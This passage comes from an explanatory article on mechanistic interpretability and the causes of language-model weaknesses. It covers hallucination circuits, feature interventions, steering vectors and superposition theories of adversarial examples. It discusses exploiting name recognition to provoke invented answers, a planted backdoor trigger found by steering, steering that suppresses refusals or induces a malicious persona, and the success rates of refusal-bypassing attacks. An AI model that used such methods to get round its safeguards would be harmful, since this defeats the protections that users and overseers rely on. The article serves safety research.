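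The graph for this apology shows two competing paths. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, while features that the researchers label "can't answer" push it to apologise. The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are active in chats generally, so the apology seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the push to apologise, and they too seem to activate by default whenever a name appears.

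The question about Michael Jordan has a different outcome. Features for Jordan activate others that the researchers label "known answer" and "known entity". These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball". As a simplified formula, the strength of the "can't answer" response is

c = b − wr,

where b is its default strength, r measures how strongly the model recognises the name, and w is how much recognition suppresses the response. The model apologises if c is greater than a, the strength of the path towards an answer. Suppose that b = 3, w = 1 and a = 1. An unknown name (r = 0) gives c = 3, so the model apologises. A familiar one with r = 2.5 gives c = 0.5, so it answers. Nothing in this formula measures whether the model knows the particular fact.

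A question that pairs a familiar name with an unfamiliar fact should therefore make the model more likely to invent an answer. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson.

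### What the interventions confirmed

The researchers then strengthened or suppressed these features in the original model.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen recognition | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Josh Batson | Strengthen recognition | Invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Suppress recognition | Eventually declines to answer |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress recognition | Sometimes gives replies such as "Hypothetical" |
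| Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |

Four of the five results fit the proposed mechanism, but the last does not, because a stronger signal that the name is unknown should have made the model more likely to decline. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

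This case only partly meets the standard. The interventions mostly confirmed the cause, but the researchers used the mechanism to explain an invented answer rather than to predict a new trigger. They could have ranked several hundred names by how strongly each activates the recognition features, then asked the model about facts it had not learned. The highest-ranked names should lead to the most invented answers.

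They also report no fix. Suppressing recognition in every conversation would probably make the model express doubt about facts it can recall, as it did with Jordan. A better fix would have to detect whether the model can recall the specific fact, and it is unclear whether any internal signal shows this.

Anyone can exploit this weakness by asking an obscure question about a famous person, but they have little control over what the model invents. People may well make the same mistake. A quiz contestant who recognises a director's name might credit the director with a well-known film by someone else.

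### What tracing can miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases for publication. The replacement model also imitates the original imperfectly, so the researchers add the difference back as an error term, which they can't interpret. This error may well be larger for inputs such as glitch tokens and optimised gibberish, which are among the best candidates for machine-specific exploits.

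The method also copies the original model's attention for each prompt and treats it as fixed. The graph can show what information attention brings to a token, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. The graph would therefore miss part of any exploit that works by redirecting attention.

The researchers may also misinterpret a feature. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal methods are too fragile unless researchers also test a model's behaviour in many contexts. It cites a classifier that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The classifier was trained on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Similarly, the features labelled "known answer" might partly represent fame. They would then never have measured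 the model's knowledge, so its mistake about Karpathy would not be a misjudgement of what it knows.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important parts of a model's processing, so failing to find a problem is only modest evidence that there is none.

### From a steering vector to an input

An intervention can produce a behaviour without showing which input would trigger it. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations. The vector is usually the difference between two averages, like the direction that Huang and colleagues subtracted to reduce bias.

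An algorithm can also search for steering vectors without being given a target behaviour. It adds a vector of fixed length to an early layer and adjusts the vector's direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Researchers then read what the steered model writes. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to praise cheese whenever a sum begins with 0 + 0. In small models, this kind of search has brought out such planted replies using only a sum without the trigger. But it doesn't reveal the trigger, so researchers would still have to find out that the zeros set off the behaviour.

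Some steered states may have no matching input. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering is zero. A model has a limited number of possible prompts, and each produces a single point in a continuous space of activations. Adding a vector almost always moves the activations to a point that no prompt produces. The proof also covers vectors calculated from averages. Even if someone chooses a vector to match another prompt's activations at one token, the activations will almost certainly differ at the next.

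The proof has limited bearing on exploits, because an attacker does not need an exact match. If you add a random number between 0 and 1 to a whole number, the chance of getting another whole number is zero, but the result is always within 0.5 of a whole number. Similarly, a prompt whose activations are close enough to the steered ones might produce the same answer. Mishra and colleagues leave this possibility for future work.

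The number of possible prompts does not rule out close matches either. Covering a ball in 2,000 dimensions with balls half its radius takes at least 2^2,000 balls, or about 10^602. Pythia-6.9B has roughly 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, far too few to come that close to every point, but its vocabulary allows more than 10^602 prompts of 130 tokens. Long prompts are therefore numerous enough, but a model does not spread them evenly through the space, so there may be none near a given steered state.

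Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered each model with one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model a malicious persona, and tested each vector on ten prompts. Their algorithm tries every token in the first position until the activations match, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token whenever the researchers had steered the model. This is weak evidence about prompts in general, because after one token a model can reach only as many states as there are tokens in its vocabulary.

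When the researchers instead chose the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded as it would without steering. Steering had evidently not moved the model's activations close to those of a different prompt of the same length.

They also tried longer prompts that began with example exchanges. In Llama, the longest of these often suppressed refusals, as steering did, but they moved the activations further from the steered state. The model can therefore behave similarly with different activations, so a prompt may produce the behaviour even if no one has found a prompt that reproduces the steered state.

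Conversely, a model can be vulnerable to steering and still resist a text attack. In one comparison, a simple text attack overcame refusals in 93% of cases on an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and steering did so in 99%. On a version trained to resist disturbances of its activations, the text attack succeeded in 0% of cases, but steering still succeeded in 91%. The test detected refusals by looking for set phrases, which is crude but unlikely to account for so large a gap.

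The Karpathy example shows how researchers can connect an intervention to a question that a user might ask. Artificially activating the recognition features made the model invent answers about unknown people, and Karpathy's name activated some, but not all, of the same features without any intervention.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot perceive

Tracing a mechanism explains one weakness, but not why models have such weaknesses in general. Two influential explanations come from research on image recognition. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks learn patterns in the data that help predict the correct label but that people don't perceive. An attacker can change these patterns without changing what a person sees.

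Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the experiment behind this proposal. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to make a network mislabel them, then trained a network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The trained network still classified ordinary images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained information about the labels, because training on meaningless noise would not have taught the network to recognise real objects.

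### Interference between crowded features

Gorton and Lewis favour a different theory, based on superposition. Features have to overlap when they outnumber a network's dimensions, as the unembedding vectors of tokens do. When the network reads the strength of feature j from its activations h, it gets

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i),

where v_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is its true strength. The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because an ordinary input activates few features at once. But suppose that 30 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and that an attacker raises each of them by 0.2. Together they add 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6 to the target, although each contributes only 0.02. If the network treats a feature as present above 0.5, it will detect something that isn't there.

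Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks become more vulnerable to attack as they pack in more features per dimension, though they were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When each feature occurred less often in the data, the networks packed more of them in and generally became easier to attack. They also trained networks to withstand attacks, and these packed in fewer features, so the relationship holds in both directions, at least in these networks.

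Gorton and Lewis could not directly control superposition in ResNet18, a real image-recognition network. They trained separate networks to break its activations down into features. This worked better on versions of ResNet18 that resisted attacks, which they take as a sign that those versions have less superposition. One type of attack also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as the theory would predict. But this evidence is indirect, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that there may be other causes.

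Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their small networks received evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most evidence. The researchers calculated the best attack from how the classes overlapped inside the network, and it was almost parallel to the attacks that a gradient search found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

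Real classifiers gave less uniform results. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into ten classes and limited the number of dimensions just before the final step. The predicted pattern of interference had a correlation of 0.89 with the effects of actual attacks on the other classes when the network had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified 59% of normal pictures correctly, while the ten-dimensional one classified 89% correctly. Networks without this limit could also show the effect. When the researchers trained them with a setting that shrinks the weights, the networks concentrated most of their information in fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose as high as 0.79.

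Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create weaknesses but is not necessary for them. Hidden predictive patterns are not necessary either, because their small networks had weaknesses even though the researchers had defined the correct answer entirely by the visible evidence. But these networks cannot show whether such patterns cause weaknesses in models trained on real data. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not settle this either, because Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations activated interfering combinations of useful features, which could also have taught the network something about real images.

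### What the theories predict

Attacks that exploit predictive patterns in the data should transfer between any models that learn those patterns, even if the models arrange them differently inside, whereas attacks that exploit interference should transfer only between models whose features overlap in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer between their small networks depended on which features tended to occur together in the training data. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the features in a circular order, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% transferred.

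This supports the interference theory, but models trained on similar data can also learn the same predictive patterns. The transfer of optimised prompts between language models that share training data therefore fits both theories.

Predictions about larger models are less definite. A larger model can learn subtler patterns, so it might have more weaknesses that people don't share. It might also learn better cues and rely less on fragile ones. For interference, suppose that an attacker can adjust n features by a total amount ε = √(Σδ_i²), where δ_i is the change in feature i, and that each feature overlaps with the target by about 1/√d, as random directions in d dimensions typically do. The best attack then shifts the target by about

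ε√(n/d).

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is about 2.2ε, so the indirect attack is more than twice as strong as a perturbation of the same size applied directly to the target. Doubling the dimensions weakens the attack if the number of features stays the same, but makes no difference if the model also learns twice as many features. The theory therefore predicts that larger models will be safer only if they have fewer features per dimension.

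Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues tested attacks on language models or measured how vulnerability changes with a model's size. Text also gives an attacker less freedom than an image. An attacker can raise many features by tiny amounts by adjusting every pixel, whereas choosing a different token changes many features at once by fixed amounts. A long prompt offers more choices, and the lists of animals that steered Qwen2.5-14B combined many weak influences. But learned associations between animals and numbers could add up in the same way, so those lists do not show that overlapping features were the cause.
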